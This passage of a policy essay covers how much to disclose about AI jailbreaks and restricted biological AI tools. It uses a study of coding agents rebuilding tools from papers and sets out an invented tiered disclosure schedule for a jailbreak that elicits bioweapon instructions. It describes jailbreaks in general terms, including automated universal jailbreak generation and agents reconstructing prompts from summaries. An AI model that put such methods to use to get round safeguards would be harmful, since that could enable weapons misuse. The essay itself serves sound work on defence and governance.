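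The commercial tool matters most here because it is the only one whose code was actually secret. But the score measured only whether the rebuilt version produced chemically valid molecules, which may have no useful effect. ProteinMPNN was a harder test, but the agents may have memorized it during training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the commercial tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues are therefore right to claim that agents can rebuild selected functions, not whole tools.

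Even with those limits, the results count against relying on hidden code as a safeguard. Withholding all but the abstract made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, the average score was 84.5 per cent with the abstract alone and 92.2 per cent with the full paper. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that if people can reverse-engineer a closed tool from limited public information, they may undermine the safeguards against its misuse.

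The agents did, however, receive the training data, so the study does not show how they would have done without it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues want more research on controlling dangerous data. A tier that protects data may work better than one that protects code, since an agent can write a program from a description but cannot deduce the results of experiments it has never seen. On the same day, AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was effective, but that someone who has the missing data might be able to undo it with further training.

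Nobody in the study tried to rebuild a jailbreak, but the danger is probably greater with jailbreaks. A jailbreak can be a single page of text, and a description of how it works may contain most of what an attacker needs. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a similar technique might need only a hint about where to search.

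The study suggests a practical check, however. Before publishing a summary of a jailbreak, a coordinator could test whether a capable coding agent in a sealed environment can produce a working prompt, both with the summary and without it. If the agent succeeds in two of 20 attempts without the summary and 12 of 20 with it (invented figures), the summary reveals too much. If it succeeds twice either way, withholding the summary protects very little. The coordinator would have to repeat the check as agents improve, because a more capable agent might recover the prompt from a summary that was previously safe.

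### Who decides access

Somebody has to decide who gets access to each restricted tier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate and ways of verifying it. Controlled access also allows oversight of how people use a tool after they get it.

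Checks of this kind favour people with a university or company behind them. That is reasonable for pathogen data, which few people can use without a laboratory. It would work badly for jailbreaks, because many good finders work alone and writing a prompt doesn't require a laboratory. A coordinator could accept a record of careful past reports instead of an affiliation. Credentials also don't guarantee that someone is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any test of legitimacy, sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

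IBBIS, which controls access to the data, may also have an interest in who gets it. Alexanian works for IBBIS and is an author of the papers the data comes from, and other authors work for companies that make or use the screening software. A researcher who suspected that the patches were weaker than reported would have to ask an author's organisation for the evidence. The expert committee is a partial safeguard, and there is no sign that anyone has been refused unfairly. A rule that authors take no part in decisions about access to their own data would be easy to add.

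Research institutions have a similar conflict when they review their own dual-use work. A 2014 US policy required universities and other institutions to set up committees to decide whether certain federally funded studies counted as dual-use research of concern. An institution gains grants and prestige from a striking paper, so it has a reason to find the risk acceptable. The agency that funded the work reviews the institution's plan for managing the risk, but it wants results to show for its money. NIH was in that position in the H5N1 case because it had funded both studies and ran the advisory board.

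A university benefits from publication, so if it plays down a danger it will tend to publish too much. The conflict of interest at AI companies has the opposite effect, because a vendor that plays down a flaw benefits from silence and will tend to publish too little. Moving the decision to a reviewer with no stake in the outcome would help in both cases, but the default rules would have to differ, with the reviewer able to delay publication by a university and to require it from a vendor.

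### A tiered scheme for one jailbreak

Suppose the jailbreak of Alder's hosted model, which also works on Birch's and Cedar's models, produces instructions for a biological weapon. The finder reports it to Alder and to a coordinator on day 0. Alder blocks it on day 10, Birch on day 20 and Cedar on day 45. The names and figures are again invented.

| Audience | By day 2 | Day 30 | Day 45, after the last fix | One year |
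|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | The prompt and how often it works | The other vendors' progress | The reworded prompts used to test the fixes | Any new variants |
| Birch and Cedar | The prompt and how often it works on their own models | The other vendors' progress | The reworded prompts used to test the fixes | Any new variants |
| Government institute | The prompt and the model's harmful answers | Which vendors have a fix | Results of tests on the fixes | A review of what must stay secret |
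| Vetted researchers | Nothing | Nothing beyond the public notice | The prompt and success rates, without the harmful answers | Any new variants |
| Public | Nothing | That the jailbreak exists, its subject and severity, the vendors affected, and the dates of the report and each fix | The general type of attack, if an agent can't rebuild the prompt from it | The prompt, if it no longer works on any available model |

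The harmful answers go only to the government institute, which needs them to judge how dangerous the jailbreak is. The vendors can build and test a filter without seeing the instructions Alder's model gave for making a weapon. These answers stay restricted permanently, because the instructions are just as dangerous after the prompt is blocked.

Researchers receive the prompt only after the fixes because each extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. If 20 people at the vendors, the coordinator and the institute have the prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it before the last fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. Adding 30 researchers would raise it to about 39 per cent. Their help in finding variants is valuable, but most of it will still be useful on day 46. A coordinator could make an exception for one or two people whose skills the vendors lack.

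The public hears on day 30 even though Cedar has no fix. Naming Cedar may attract attackers, but they will have to find the method themselves. Suppose Cedar's model has one unit of misuse a day, the notice doubles that, and Cedar would have taken 100 days to fix the flaw without publicity. Without the notice, there would be 100 units of misuse. If the notice gets Cedar to fix the flaw by day 45, there would be 60 units, 30 before the notice and 30 after it. The notice reduces total misuse as long as the fix arrives before day 65. If the institute confirms that Cedar's engineers need longer than that, the coordinator should leave Cedar's name out until the fix is ready.

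From day 30 the finder may say in public anything that the notice contains, including who found the jailbreak.

The year's review also requires the prompt to fail on old copies of open-weight models, so a prompt that still works on one of them might stay restricted for many years. The public would still know that the jailbreak existed and how each vendor responded.

Governments are the hardest audience to define. If all three vendors are American, the obvious recipient is an American institute, but a biological attack could happen anywhere. Countries that had supplied H5N1 samples had a strong claim to the results, and a government told of a threat on day 30, a month after Washington, would have similar grounds for complaint. Giving every government the prompt on day 2 would share it far too widely. The coordinator could tell a wider group of governments that a serious jailbreak exists, and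 give the prompt only to institutes that can help test the fixes.

The schedule also needs a rule for leaks. If the prompt appears on a public forum on day 12, the coordinator should publish the notice that day and give the remaining vendors whatever help they need. Attackers can already read the prompt, so waiting until day 30 would only keep the notice from people who could act on it.
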